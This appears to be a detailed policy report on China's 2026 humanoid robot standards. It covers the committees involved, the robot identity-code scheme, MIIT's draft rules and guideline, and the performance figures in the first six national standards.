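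Large companies can send people to more than one committee, but a start-up with 50 engineers can't easily do that. Huawei, iFlytek, UBTech and Hisense all have members on MIIT/TC8 and took part in TC28's June session on the intelligence of consumer devices.

The choice of committee for a subject also matters to foreign companies. MIIT/TC8 has no foreign-owned members, while Siemens helped SC42's working group on models develop two national standards for large AI models, which SAC published in December 2025. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in either standard.

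### Who speaks for China abroad

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards, each have one member per country, and SAC is China's member in both. For each international committee, SAC names a Chinese "mirror" organization to collect Chinese views and put forward experts. TC28 mirrors the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, JTC 1. SC42 mirrors that committee's AI subcommittee, which has the confusingly similar name ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

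More than 100 Chinese experts from SC42 are registered in the international AI subcommittee, and they lead its working groups on data and on computational approaches to AI. As of December 2025, SESEC counted six published international standards that they had led and five more in development. The eleven standards cover subjects such as data quality, the controllability of automated systems and risks in generative AI, but none is specifically about embodied intelligence.

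The generative AI project shows how a mirror committee can work on international and national standards at once. Experts from Alibaba Cloud were contributing to the international document while drafting a Chinese standard on the same subject. They planned to borrow the international framework but substantially change the technical content. Many of the Chinese experts at the December meeting wanted to publish the national version first, partly to gain an early advantage. A group that published a national robot standard first could arrive at an ISO meeting with a finished text and some experience of using it.

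ISO's robot committee, TC 299, has a Swedish secretariat and 33 participating countries. ISO lists 34 published standards for it and 23 in development. China's national robot committee covers the same field and is most likely TC 299's Chinese mirror committee. Two of TC 299's working groups are directly relevant to humanoids. WG 12 covers the safety of industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including legged robots, and WG 16 covers humanoid robot datasets.

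*Humanoid robot datasets*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists 9 January 2026 as the start date for the first part of a WG 16 standard. It covers general requirements for datasets, a subject close to that of the Chinese documents on training data. It is unclear which country leads the project, so it can't be counted as a Chinese success.

A better-documented Chinese success came at the IEC, which published a standard for elderly-care robots in early 2025. China led its development, according to Xinhua's *China leads global effort with intl standard for elderly-care robots* (2025). The standard gives benchmarks for designing, making, testing and certifying such robots, whatever their shape, so it might cover a humanoid that helps an old person out of bed.

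In some areas there is little foreign work to follow. According to Beijing Daily's article on the six national humanoid standards, the part on decision-making and planning doesn't adopt an international standard because no comparable one exists abroad. China could propose one, but other countries may not accept Chinese performance figures just because they came first.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) offers another route. Its members are governments, and MIIT represents China there. On 19 February 2026, nine days before HEIS, one of its study groups set up a focus group on embodied AI for multimedia technologies. A focus group does preparatory work and leaves the standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations, to the study group. The new group met in Hangzhou from 13 to 16 October for its first plenary outside Geneva. Nearly 400 experts from 43 countries attended, according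 to *43国专家齐聚杭州 合力推进具身智能国际标准建设* (Zhang and Cui, 2026).

CAICT's benchmark may also become the basis for an international standard. People's Daily reported in March that an international project based on YD/T 6770 was in preparation, but did not name the organization. By June the ITU study group had a draft Recommendation on the same subject, *Proposed updates for Consent* (2026), which concerns a framework for benchmarking and assessing embodied AI systems. "Consent" starts the ITU's faster approval procedure. The shared subject and the timing are the only evidence that the two projects are connected.

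MIIT/TC8 has no known mirror role in ISO or the IEC. It can write Chinese texts that others propose abroad, and its members can join international groups as experts through SAC or, in the ITU, through the ministry. But Yin Chengxin of its secretariat told Yang that the committee planned to help with the overall design of international standards for humanoids, to lead some of them, and to work more closely with international standards bodies on safety, ethics and how people and robots coexist. Its host, CIE, also has contacts through the World Robot Conference, which 28 international organizations support.

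If ISO ever created a separate committee for humanoids, SAC could give CIE, which hosts MIIT/TC8, a more formal position by naming it the Chinese mirror organization. Mirror organizations don't have to be national committees. In SESEC's translation of a list that SAC published in 2021, a civil aviation academy is the mirror for airport infrastructure, and a chemical research institute is the mirror for part of the work on coatings. The national robot committee and CESI would presumably want the humanoid position as well.

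### The guidelines begun in Shanghai

Another international document began with no public sign that any of these organizations were involved. On 17 July 2026, the organizers of a forum on AI standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai launched the drafting of the Global Guidelines on Industrial Embodied Intelligence. The guidelines are for manufacturers and will cover perception, planning, cooperation among machines, interaction with people, safety and ethics, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026).

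China Daily doesn't name the organization in charge of the guidelines. Two of the speakers had United Nations roles, but that doesn't make the guidelines a UN project. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called for standards that protect human dignity and for technical indicators that change as systems develop. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, described the panel's work and China's experience. MIIT/TC8 was holding its own meeting in Shaoxing that day. It could still have helped draft the guidelines, but the meeting gives no reason to assume it did.

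The value of the guidelines will depend largely on who runs them. National members would have voted on a text from ISO or the IEC, and SAC could adopt it as a Chinese standard through a regular procedure. A text from a conference forum has no such standing, and "global" may describe only its intended readership.

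## March to July 2026: identity numbers, safety work and new projects

On 22 May 2026 MIIT/TC8 launched a platform in Beijing E-Town that tracks humanoid robots by identity number. In February the committee had only asked the industry to cooperate on such a system. It released the *人形机器人 全生命周期管理规范*, a specification for managing humanoids over their whole life cycle, with the platform. The specification sets the format of the number and lists duties for everyone who handles a robot from manufacture to scrapping.

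The launch took place on Friday 22 May. Chen (2026) reported it that day in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了*, and Jiang, in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*, also places it on a Friday. The date is easy to mistake because English reports kept appearing for weeks. CGTN (2026) reported it on 28 May, and Beijing's city government posted Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) on 10 June.

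The committee had some reason to hurry. Three days before the launch, Ticong (2026) reported in *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* that Hubei province was preparing to assign its own ID numbers to certain humanoids. If other provinces had followed with their own formats, a robot made in one province and sold in another could have had two numbers.

### The 29 characters

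The identity number has four parts, which Chen describes in most detail.

| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The country of origin |
| 3 to 6 | The manufacturer |
| 7 to 12 | The model, including its technical features and when it left the factory |
| 13 to 29 | The individual robot |

The first two characters of the code follow the national standard for country codes, so a Chinese robot's number presumably starts with the letters CN, although English-language reports often call it a "29-digit" code.

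Dong Jian of CESI told Chen that the difficulty lay in compatibility and consensus rather than technology, because the leading makers already had their own numbering schemes. The committee consulted more than 50 makers, including Unitree and UBTech, and settled on a fixed structure in which companies can choose some of the content. A maker could probably fit its old serial numbers into the last 17 characters.

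Anyone who sees a robot on the street can scan its code with a phone to find the manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). The specification also provides for a "product technical file" with the robot's main parameters. Beijing Daily describes the platform as a tool for more precise government regulation, so officials presumably have access to its fuller records, but the rules on access for owners, repairers and insurers do not appear to be public.

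The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* also reports that the system logs joint wear, battery status and the history of the robot's AI training. A fixed number can't hold that information, so every robot would have to keep sending data to the platform. Chen, Xinhua and Guangming Daily don't describe such a connection, so the claim is best treated with caution.

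Reports also disagree about who issues the codes. Guangming Daily says the platform does, while Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) says the companies do. Both may be partly right, since the maker may choose the serial number and the platform may then register the resulting code.

### The 28,000 robots

Chen reported that by the day of the launch, the platform had assigned identity codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies. Xinhua's English report wrongly gives these as results "since its launch". China Electronics News was still using the figure of 28,000 on 14 August. The figure therefore reflects the work the committee and the makers had done before May and doesn't measure how quickly companies joined afterwards.

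Economic Information Daily reported that Chinese makers shipped only about 17,000 humanoids in 2025, so the 28,000 must include robots from other years or robots not yet sold. The 200 models covered only about 60 percent of those that makers had released by the end of 2025, when some 140 companies were making humanoids.

Unitree has connected all its machines to the platform, Xinhua reported on 9 June. Wang Qizhou, a deputy general manager at Unitree, said that managing robots throughout their life cycle would help turn them from demonstration samples into products that work steadily under load. Identity numbers would help with this indirectly, by making it easier for a maker to find and fix every robot with the same faulty motor.

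### From factory to scrapping

Under the specification, makers must control quality throughout production and give each humanoid its code before it leaves the factory. Yu Xiuming, the CESI vice-president, summed this up as "no code, no leaving the factory". Every humanoid sold or used in China also needs an entry in a product information system.

If the same type of battery overheats in several hospitals, the maker has to recall the robots at once and update their entries. When a wrist motor fails, the hospital should call a qualified service company. To replace a key part, that company needs authorization from "the managing party", a term the press reports don't define. After the repair, the company links the code to the robot again and retests the robot.

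When a robot is scrapped, somebody has to erase its stored data, which in a hospital could include pictures of patients, and cancel all its links to accounts and systems. A licensed company takes the battery. The specification forbids refurbishing a scrapped robot and putting it back on the market, though the reports mention no ban on selling a working robot second-hand.

Most of these duties are sensible, but the one on repairs could be a problem for independent workshops. If the managing party turns out to be the manufacturer, it could refuse to authorize cheaper competitors. Some refusals would be legitimate, since a badly fitted joint can injure people.

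Xie Shaofeng, the committee's chair, told Xinhua that liability was one reason for the scheme. Xie said that without a real-time, trustworthy chain of data, it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective. An identity number provides only part of that chain. If the hospital's robot hits a nurse, investigators could use the number to find the maker and learn whether anyone had replaced the shoulder motor. They would need the robot's logs to find out whether it misread a command or failed to see the nurse, and the published accounts of the specification don't mention a duty to keep logs.

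Guangming Daily gives the example of a humanoid in Macau that reportedly startled passers-by in March before police took it away. A code would have led the police to the manufacturer, but they would still have had to find the robot's operator, because none of the code's 29 characters identifies that person.

The committee intends to write more standards that build on the identity number, covering identity recognition, product certification and electronic geofencing, which is software that keeps a machine inside a permitted area or out of a forbidden one. Geofencing would make the number a way to control robots as well as identify them. Yu told Chen that the aim was to keep humanoids under control in whatever field or job they moved into.

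### A group standard, for now

Xinhua's English report describes the specification in legal language, saying that it "mandates" the code, "enforces" a strict rule of "no code, no market access" and leaves manufacturers "obligated" to recall defective products. A reader would reasonably conclude that a humanoid without a code had become illegal in China.

Guangming Daily reported in early June that only group standards existed so far, and that sector standards and mandatory national standards were in development. Group standards are voluntary, even when their text uses the word "must". Economic Information Daily likewise describes the specification as "reference guidance" for manufacturers, importers, sellers, users, recyclers and regulators.

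CIE probably published the group standard, because a society can issue group standards, unlike a ministry's committee, and Beijing Daily says CIE and CESI organized the drafting. SESEC's earlier list included an MIIT/TC8 sector-standard project on the same subject, which is presumably the parallel version that Guangming Daily mentions.

Companies can still bind themselves to the specification by declaring that they follow it. By early June, more than 30 leading makers had signed agreements to join the scheme, as had members of a network of 20 cities that cooperate on AI, including Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo. The terms of these agreements do not appear to be public. If a city bought only coded robots for its own hospitals and offices, makers would need codes to sell to it, even if they had never signed an agreement.

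Existing law can also hold a maker liable for selling a dangerous product, whether or not it has adopted the specification, so the duty to recall defective robots adds less than it seems to. The duties that depend on the specification are to code each robot, file an entry and get authorization for repairs.

### The ministry's draft rule on codes

MIIT has since begun to make identity codes compulsory by another route. On 5 November, Yicai reported, it published draft interim measures on robot product identification codes. Comments were due by 5 December, according to *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026), a report on the technology news site IT Home. The draft covers all robots, including factory arms and service robots.

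CFi.CN's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a financial site's summary, gives the main duties:

- A manufacturer gets its codes through an official service platform. In general it may claim up to three times as many in a year as the number of robots it made the year before, so a company that made 1,000 robots could claim 3,000 codes. It can ask for more if it supplies evidence of its output.
- It puts a code on each robot before the robot leaves the factory, in at least three forms: one stored digitally, one for people to read and one for machines to read. Nobody should be able to alter or erase the code.
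- Within 20 working days it files the code on the platform. The platform cancels any code from the previous year that the manufacturer hasn't filed by 31 January.
- For robots already sold when the measures take effect, it files its own serial numbers.

The limit on claims is presumably meant to stop companies from hoarding codes or using them to exaggerate their production. The last rule should mean that makers don't have to recall old robots to relabel them.

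The draft requires codes that follow GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended national standard from the national robot committee, rather than MIIT/TC8's format. The four parts of a code under this standard are the manufacturer, a product description, a sequence number and "other codes". As IT Home points out, companies may normally ignore a GB/T standard, but once an administrative rule such as the ministry's cites it, the standard becomes binding in practice wherever that rule applies.

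IT Home describes GB/T 48541-2026 as still open for comment, but SAC normally numbers a standard only when approving it. Either SAC had already approved the standard, or it had reserved the number in advance.

When MIIT/TC8 appealed for cooperation on identity at HEIS in February 2026, at least two other committees were already working on numbers for the same robots. SC42 had reviewed a draft on humanoid product codes in December, and SAC had approved the project for the national code in January. More than one department of the ministry was also working on the subject. National Business Daily says Equipment Industry Department I wrote the draft measures, while Fan Bin, the official who explained the ministry's next steps on the May scheme to Xinhua, came from the Science and Technology Department.

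MIIT could still combine the two schemes, either by making the May platform the official service platform or by allowing parts of the 29-character format in the "other codes". If it does neither, makers that adopted the committee's format early will have to change it for new robots. The rest of the specification, on repairs, recalls and recycling, could still apply either way because the draft measures, as CFi.CN summarizes them, deal only with codes.

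### A standard for substations

In June 2026 MIIT asked for comments on a group of proposed sector standards, including one on technical requirements for humanoids in electrical substations, where equipment needs regular inspection.

Wheeled robots miss about 30 percent of the inspection points. A humanoid could climb steps to reach some of them and might use its arms to get to others, such as those behind a cabinet door. But Xinhua reported on 22 June that potential users don't dare to use humanoids, can't use them, or find that they don't work well.

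The 30 percent figure is better evidence that wheeled robots are limited than that humanoids are needed. A four-legged robot can also climb steps, and a fixed camera may be the cheapest way to watch a single dial. Xinhua doesn't estimate how many of the blind spots a humanoid could reach. The case for humanoids is strongest for jobs that require hands as well as legs.

The proposed standard would cover terminology, rules for deployment and requirements in eight areas. The reports don't list these areas, but the setting suggests what some of them should be. Strong electric fields can disturb sensors and radio links. A humanoid is also more likely than a wheeled robot to fall over, and one a metre and a half tall would be dangerous if it fell towards live equipment. A useful requirement might be a minimum distance from live parts equal to the usual distance plus the robot's full height.

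In June MIIT was still asking whether to start work on the standard, so companies were commenting on a proposal and could not yet object to a particular distance or test. Even if the ministry approves the project, drafting, public comment and review are still to come. MIIT does not appear to have announced a draft or a finished standard by early December. If the drafters met the six-month target Jiang Lei gave in February, a project approved in the autumn would produce a standard in spring 2027.

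The standard would be voluntary, like nearly all sector standards. That may matter less in the power sector than elsewhere, because a few state-owned companies run China's grid. If one of them, such as China Southern Power Grid, wrote the standard into its purchasing terms, makers of inspection robots would have little choice but to comply.

The ministry proposed several other projects at the same time. One concerns appliance factories, because several appliance makers already use humanoids and want to know how well they perform. It would provide indicators and a method for assessing the robots' work, which Xinhua expects to serve as a reference for other industries. If the indicators include cost and speed as well as success, a factory could use the method to compare a humanoid with another humanoid or with a conventional arm.

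Two more proposals cover after-sales service and systems for connecting humanoids, and Tang adds one on automated battery swapping. The after-sales standard would apply to embodied intelligence generally, so makers of four-legged robots could use it too. It would also fit well with the lifecycle specification, which calls for qualified repairers but needs a definition of qualified repair.

### Standards Week in Shaoxing

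MIIT/TC8 held its annual plenary in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, as part of a "Standards Week" that ran from July 14 to 17. Hundreds of people from government, companies, universities and research institutes attended, according to Ma.

Ke Jixin, the vice-minister who had spoken at the committee's founding, told them that standards must not remain on paper. He said the industry was moving from single prototypes and stage shows to batch deliveries, which required much closer coordination between development, production, testing and use. At the time the committee had a standard system, a list of priorities and a specification that was still voluntary, so his demand applied partly to the committee itself, which had to finish standards before companies could use them.

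One of the industry's speakers, Wang He, founder and chief technology officer of the robot maker Galbot, wanted a single AI model to serve as both "brain" and "cerebellum", so that the same system would understand a task and control the movements. This could complicate the committee's work, because Chinese policy has treated the two as separate parts since 2023. A standard for the interface between them would be of little use for robots without one, but a test of whether a robot completes its task would work for both designs.

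Two accounts of Standards Week also differ on whether a seventh working group, on data, had been set up. Ma, writing in China Daily on 21 July, reports its "official establishment" as WG7. In an interview published on 14 August, Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang that the committee had been planning the group that week. Most likely, the committee announced the group in Shaoxing and was still organizing it a month later. Neither Ma nor Yang reports whether it has a chair, members or a first project.

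According to Ma, the group should help data circulate between companies and keep its use within the law. These aims can conflict, since the recordings most useful for training home robots come from inside people's homes.

### A framework for safety

The committee also presented its research on a framework for safety standards during Standards Week. Yin told Yang that the framework combines active and passive safety and covers a robot's development, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement.

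In cars, brakes that prevent a crash are active safety, and airbags that limit injuries are passive safety. In a humanoid, software that detects a child and stops the arm would be active, while soft padding and a motor too weak to break a bone would be passive. Combining the two makes sense because each can protect people when the other fails. The software may not recognize a child under a blanket, and padding won't help much if a 60-kilogram robot falls down the stairs.

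Humanoids need a different approach to emergency stops because the kind used on industrial robots can make them more dangerous. When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, the arm brakes and stays where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so if it loses power it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A standard could require the robot to kneel or sit before the power is cut, but it would also have to specify how long that may take and what the robot should do if someone is in the way.

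The framework was still at the research stage in July. Yin said in general terms that it should let people identify risks, constrain behaviour and trace responsibility. The identity scheme helps with tracing responsibility, but identifying risks and constraining behaviour will need quantitative tests.

### Keeping up with the technology

Yin told Yang that traditional industries upgrade their technology over years, while humanoid robotics changes monthly and sometimes weekly. The committee therefore wants companies to do the preliminary research for a standard earlier, while they are building prototypes and training models, and to apply the finished standard when mass production begins.

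A company that makes robotic hands might be testing three kinds of fingertip sensor. Under the old approach, it would choose one, sell it for a year or two and then send an engineer to a committee meeting. Under the new one, the committee would learn about the tests while they were running and could start drafting a common test method from the results. That could save considerable time. It would also give an advantage to companies with many prototypes and staff to spare, and the standard might end up favouring their designs over their rivals'. The committee could limit this risk by testing several companies' products before it settles on a method.

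Yin said companies adopt a standard voluntarily when it solves a problem they have, is practical to follow and makes them more efficient. By that measure, a shared data format should spread easily, because it saves companies from recording the same movements again. Makers have less reason to adopt the identity number, because they do the paperwork while most of the benefits go to the public, the authorities and whoever has to deal with an accident. This may be one reason MIIT is now drafting a rule on codes instead of relying on the group standard.

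The committee plans to tailor its training on published standards to company size. Leading companies would learn to use standards to guide new products, while small and medium-sized ones would get the text with worked examples. The committee also wants to supply tools such as test templates and management software. These could help a small company more than the training would, since a start-up without a standards department can fill in a template much sooner than it can interpret a long technical text.

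The committee also intends to set up a platform where companies can report problems with a standard, to assess regularly where they get stuck, and to revise the text faster. Yin gave Yang no target for how fast. If revisions are frequent, a company that has just redesigned a connector to fit one edition might have to redesign it for another six months later. The committee could avoid some of this rework by keeping interfaces stable and revising only the performance levels, which are likely to go out of date first.

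### Mandatory safety standards

Yin told Yang that the committee had started research on several mandatory national standards in the first half of 2026. It wants to speed up work on binding rules for product safety, the ethics of algorithms and data privacy, and to produce "red-line" standards for the most serious risks.

Of the three subjects, product safety fits most easily within the purposes for which the Standardization Law allows mandatory standards. A limit on how hard a robot's arm may hit a person clearly qualifies. The ethics of algorithms would probably first have to be broken down into specific dangers, such as a robot ignoring an order to stop.

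None of this research had become an approved project on SAC's 27 June 2026 list of mandatory projects. The closest subject on the list is the security of AI agent applications. The internet regulator and the national cybersecurity committee are responsible for that standard, and CESI is among the drafters. It might cover some of the software in a humanoid, but probably not the arms, and is due within 18 months.

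The list also shows that MIIT's work on mandatory standards usually consists of revising existing ones for narrow types of product. All 21 of its projects are revisions, mostly for farm machinery and woodworking machines. Only five of the 29 projects on the list are new, and all five belong to other agencies. A mandatory standard for humanoids would be a bigger step for the ministry than these revisions, because it would have to decide how much risk is acceptable from a machine that few people have ever worked beside.

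One of the five new projects will replace a recommended standard from 2024 on fitting orthopaedic braces with a mandatory one. A humanoid safety standard could develop the same way, starting as a recommended text that manufacturers try out for a year or two. SAC would then have evidence on which requirements work before it made any compulsory.

SAC approves mandatory projects in batches, so the June list does not rule out a humanoid project in another batch. If SAC approved one at the end of 2026, the 24-month limit would allow until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and makers would then get a transition period before they had to comply.

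## August to December 2026: a draft guideline and the first published standards

Six months after HEIS, MIIT published its own draft guideline, the *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南（2026版）* (Guideline for the National Humanoid Robot Industry Standard System, 2026 Edition). The public could comment on it from 25 August to 23 September 2026. The draft has the same six parts as the committee's February system. It adds targets for 2028 of at least 100 finished key standards and more than 200 companies that promote and apply them.

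MIIT organized the drafting to plan its work on humanoid standards more systematically, according to Guizhou Television, which cites the ministry's website. Much of the text probably came from MIIT/TC8's secretariat. In an interview published on 14 August, Yin Chengxin told Yang that the secretariat had already produced a 建设指南 ("construction guideline"), and MIIT uses the same term in the title of its draft.

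### What the draft covers

MIIT defines humanoid robots as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" with human-like forms and capabilities that can perform complex tasks autonomously, Xinhua reports. On a strict reading, this excludes machines that only replay a dance or that a person steers by remote control. Yicai welcomed the definition in an editorial on the day the consultation opened, because it would stop companies from calling machines "humanoid" when they don't qualify. But a safety standard with the same definition could leave out remote-controlled robots, which can fall on someone just as hard as autonomous ones.

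For factories, the draft calls for requirements on how well humanoids handle objects and adapt to their surroundings in "structured and semi-structured" environments. In a structured environment, every part arrives in the same place and orientation. In a semi-structured one, the parts might lie jumbled in a bin that is always in the same spot. Conventional robot arms already do well in structured environments, so humanoids have more to offer in semi-structured ones.

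Yicai describes a section on open source that the February summaries did not mention. It covers open hardware descriptions, rules for running developer communities, data-sharing agreements and compatibility certification. A hardware description is typically a file with a robot's dimensions, weights and joint limits, which a software company could use to try its program on a simulated copy of another firm's robot before buying one. MIIT also wants to track important international standards and work towards mutual recognition of Chinese and foreign standards.

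In the editorial, Yicai argues for acting now partly because the industry is growing. Chinese makers shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97 percent of the world total, up from about 17,000 in all of 2025. Yicai wants China to use that lead to influence standards. But the editorial wrongly says the humanoid industry had revenue of more than 300 billion yuan in 2025. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) gives that figure for the whole robotics industry.

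### What the ministry's name adds

Manufacturers do not have to comply with either a ministry guideline or the committee's February system. The February system mainly guides MIIT/TC8, but MIIT can use its own guideline to steer other committees too, including those under TC28, which it administers. The ministry also gives priority to sector-standard projects from the key areas of its standard systems. The maker of robot hands that wanted a common wrist connector could therefore cite the guideline in its proposal, whichever committee it approached.

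Outsiders can also check progress against the target. It's less ambitious than it looks because Chinese and foreign bodies already had more than 100 humanoid standards in development or preliminary research when MIIT published the draft. If MIIT counts the six national and five sector standards published in October and November, 89 remain. Finishing them by the end of 2028 would mean publishing between three and four a month.

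The published summaries don't break down the 100 standards by level. If group standards count, societies such as CIE could supply many of them quickly. If MIIT means only national and sector standards, as in the 2024 guideline for AI, the target is much harder to meet and depends partly on SAC.

### Still a draft in December

MIIT does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. It will probably issue it with SAC, as it did with the smart manufacturing guide and the final AI guideline. SAC's signature would matter more than usual because the title includes the word "national".

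The final AI guideline came out a little over four months after its consultation ended. At that pace, the humanoid guideline would come out in late January 2027. The words "2026 Edition" do not rule this out, since MIIT and SAC issued the 2024 edition of the smart manufacturing guide in March 2025.

Companies are not supposed to wait for it before they put robots to work. Xinhua reports that in June MIIT and the state-owned assets regulator launched a training initiative. They want humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, with the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. The first large deployments will therefore come before most of the standards.

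### The first six national standards

SAMR approved China's first national standards for humanoid robots in October. CCTV reported on 15 October that there were six and that they would take effect on 1 April 2027. Five make up the series GB/T 48317, *Technical Requirements for Humanoid Robots*. The sixth is a specification for platforms that test humanoids in simulation.

The national robot committee led the whole set of standards, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). They did not come out of HEIS, since the projects on perception, planning, motion control and task execution already had approval in April 2025, eight months before MIIT founded MIIT/TC8. The standards were announced about 18 months after the projects were approved. That is quick for national standards, because SAC generally gives a committee roughly that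 long just to submit a text.

Beijing Daily explains the series with the example of a robot that takes a cup of water from a table, walks two metres and hands it to someone in a chair. Part 1 sets out the common terms and the general framework. Part 2, on perception, covers finding the cup and the person. Part 3 covers deciding what to do and which way to go, Part 4 covers walking, and Part 5 covers grasping the cup and handing it over. Under the simulation standard, every company is tested in the same virtual scenes with the same rules.

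E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing humanoid innovation centre, told Beijing Daily why the work started so early. Traditional industries usually produce in large volumes first and add standards later. For humanoids, the authorities wanted leading companies and research institutes to give the industry some direction at the outset, without restricting the choice of technology. E Lei compared standards to screw holes that fit any car, so a parts maker doesn't have to study each vehicle.

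The comparison only partly fits the series. Nearly all the figures Beijing Daily reports are minimum performance levels, which a robot can meet with any plug or bolt pattern. Part 1 may help with interfaces through its common architecture. The sector standards on joints and hands that MIIT issued a month later address the screw holes much more directly.

### Who drafted them

Most press reports about the drafters come from organizations, or their home regions, that wanted credit for taking part, so the table is incomplete. It lists the best-documented drafters and the MIIT/TC8 seats confirmed in published accounts.

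| Organization | Role in the national standards | Seat on MIIT/TC8 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing humanoid innovation centre | Led Part 4, co-led Parts 2, 3 and 5 | Yes (vice-chair) |
| Unitree | Part 2 | Yes (vice-chair) |
| UBTech | Part 2 | Yes |
| Xiaomi Robotics | Part 2 | Yes, through Xiaomi |
| Daimon Robotics | Part 2 | Not confirmed |
| Pujiang National Laboratory | Part 2 | Not confirmed |
| Dobot | Parts 4 and 5 | Not confirmed |
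| Jianghuai Laboratory | All six standards | Not confirmed |

The Beijing centre has the strongest claim to credit because the Beijing Municipal Government described the centre's leading roles when the projects were approved, long before any text was finished.

The source for Part 2 is Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The headline is wrong, because the article credits Daimon with only one of the six. Daimon makes camera-based touch sensors, and Gasgoo calls it the only such company among the drafters. The group apparently drew on experience with these sensors in writing the standard.

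That could help with the lack of a common technical approach to touch, a problem Peng Zhihui raised at HEIS. Gasgoo reports that the standard is about what a perception system can do, so it should leave room for other kinds of touch sensor.

金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) reports that Dobot, a Shenzhen maker of robot arms, helped draft two national standards for humanoid robots. The article ends with a note that AI generated it from third-party data, so Dobot's role needs checking against the forewords of the two standards.

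Jianghuai Laboratory, a research centre in Anhui province, took part in all six. Anhuinews also lists partners of the laboratory, including Hefei University of Technology, Anhui University and the companies Zerith and JEE Technology. It isn't clear whether the partners were drafters themselves or helped the laboratory with its share. The province's stated motive is to "seize the right to speak on standards in cutting-edge fields".

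At least four organizations worked on the national standards and are also represented in MIIT/TC8. This overlap should make the two sets of standards less likely to contradict each other. It also lets a company such as Unitree argue for the same test in both.

### What the figures require

Chinese standards distinguish between 应 ("shall") and 宜 ("should"). A robot has to meet every applicable "shall" before its maker can declare that it follows the standard, but it can miss a "should" and still conform. All six standards are voluntary, so the distinction matters only to companies that adopt them.

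Beijing Daily quotes the exact wording for only some of the figures. The table marks the others as requirements where the newspaper presents them that way.

| Ability | Figure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the movement of the whole body | At least once every 20 milliseconds | Shall |
| Controlling the motor in each joint | At least once every millisecond | Should |
| Moving a heavy object to a set place | 15 kg or more | Should |
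| Speed when close to people | 0.5 metres per second at most | Suggested |
| Updating information on the body's own state | At least 200 times per second | Presented as a requirement |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95% accuracy | Presented as a requirement |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success | Presented as a requirement |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success | Presented as a requirement |
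| Top speed of stable walking, unloaded, on flat ground | At least 1 metre per second | Presented as a requirement |

Beijing Daily is inconsistent about whether two of these figures are mandatory. It calls the limit of 0.5 metres per second a "red line" for safety, but also describes it as a suggested maximum. If it is only a suggestion, a robot that walks faster next to a person can still conform. It also says in one place that a robot "should" be able to move 15 kilograms and in another that it has to. "Should" is closer to the language of a standard and is probably right.

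The two walking speeds are compatible. A conforming robot must be able to reach one metre per second, and it should slow to half that near people.

E Lei said the figures were minimums and that the drafters had set them through repeated talks with leading companies, start-ups and users. The minimum for walking is low. The Beijing centre's own robot, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, which is more than 11 metres per second.

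The minimum success rate for grasping would be too low for many jobs. A robot that only just meets it fails with one rigid object in ten, so it would finish a job with five grasps without a mistake only 59 times in 100. A second try would raise the chance of success for each object to 99 percent if the attempts are independent. That may be good enough in a warehouse, where a dropped parcel causes a delay of a few seconds, but a robot that drops a tray of glasses can't try again.

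### Twenty milliseconds at walking speed

The slowest rate the standard allows for calculating whole-body movement is once every 20 milliseconds. At that rate, a robot walking at one metre per second moves two centimetres between calculations.

Its body sensors update 200 times per second, which gives four updates in the same period, or one every 5 millimetres. If the maker follows the suggestion for the joints, each motor gets 20 corrections in that time, or one every millimetre.

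If the robot steps on a cable, its sensors register the unexpected tilt within about five milliseconds. The joint controllers keep following the old plan, which assumed a flat floor, until the next whole-body calculation includes the tilt and shifts the robot's weight. With a cycle of 20 milliseconds, the robot may only wobble. With a cycle of 200 milliseconds, it would move 20 centimetres on the wrong plan and might already be falling. E Lei said that below 200 updates per second a humanoid basically can't move, or moves so awkwardly that it's useless for work.

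None of these limits covers the time a robot needs to detect a person. If its cameras and software took half a second to detect a child in its path, it would travel 50 centimetres at full walking speed before it began to brake. It would travel 25 centimetres at the suggested limit near people. The collision would also be gentler, because energy rises with the square of speed. A 60-kilogram robot carries 30 joules at one metre per second and 7.5 joules at half that speed. The suggested limit is therefore probably the most useful safety figure in the set, and a strong candidate for a firmer rule later.

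### Tests to go with the figures

A success rate of 90 percent means little unless everyone agrees on the objects, the lighting and the number of attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 80 percent would make at least nine out of ten grasps in about 38 percent of ten-grasp tests, but it would make at least 90 out of 100 in less than 1 percent of 100-grasp tests. A company could therefore honestly advertise that its robot passed a short test, even though the robot would very likely fail a longer one.

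Securities Times reports that work on seven national standards for humanoid robot test methods began on 13 August in Wuhan's Optics Valley, a high-technology district. The standards include general rules and tests of perception, planning and motion control. Their subjects closely match the parts of GB/T 48317, so the national robot committee is probably in charge, although the report does not name it.

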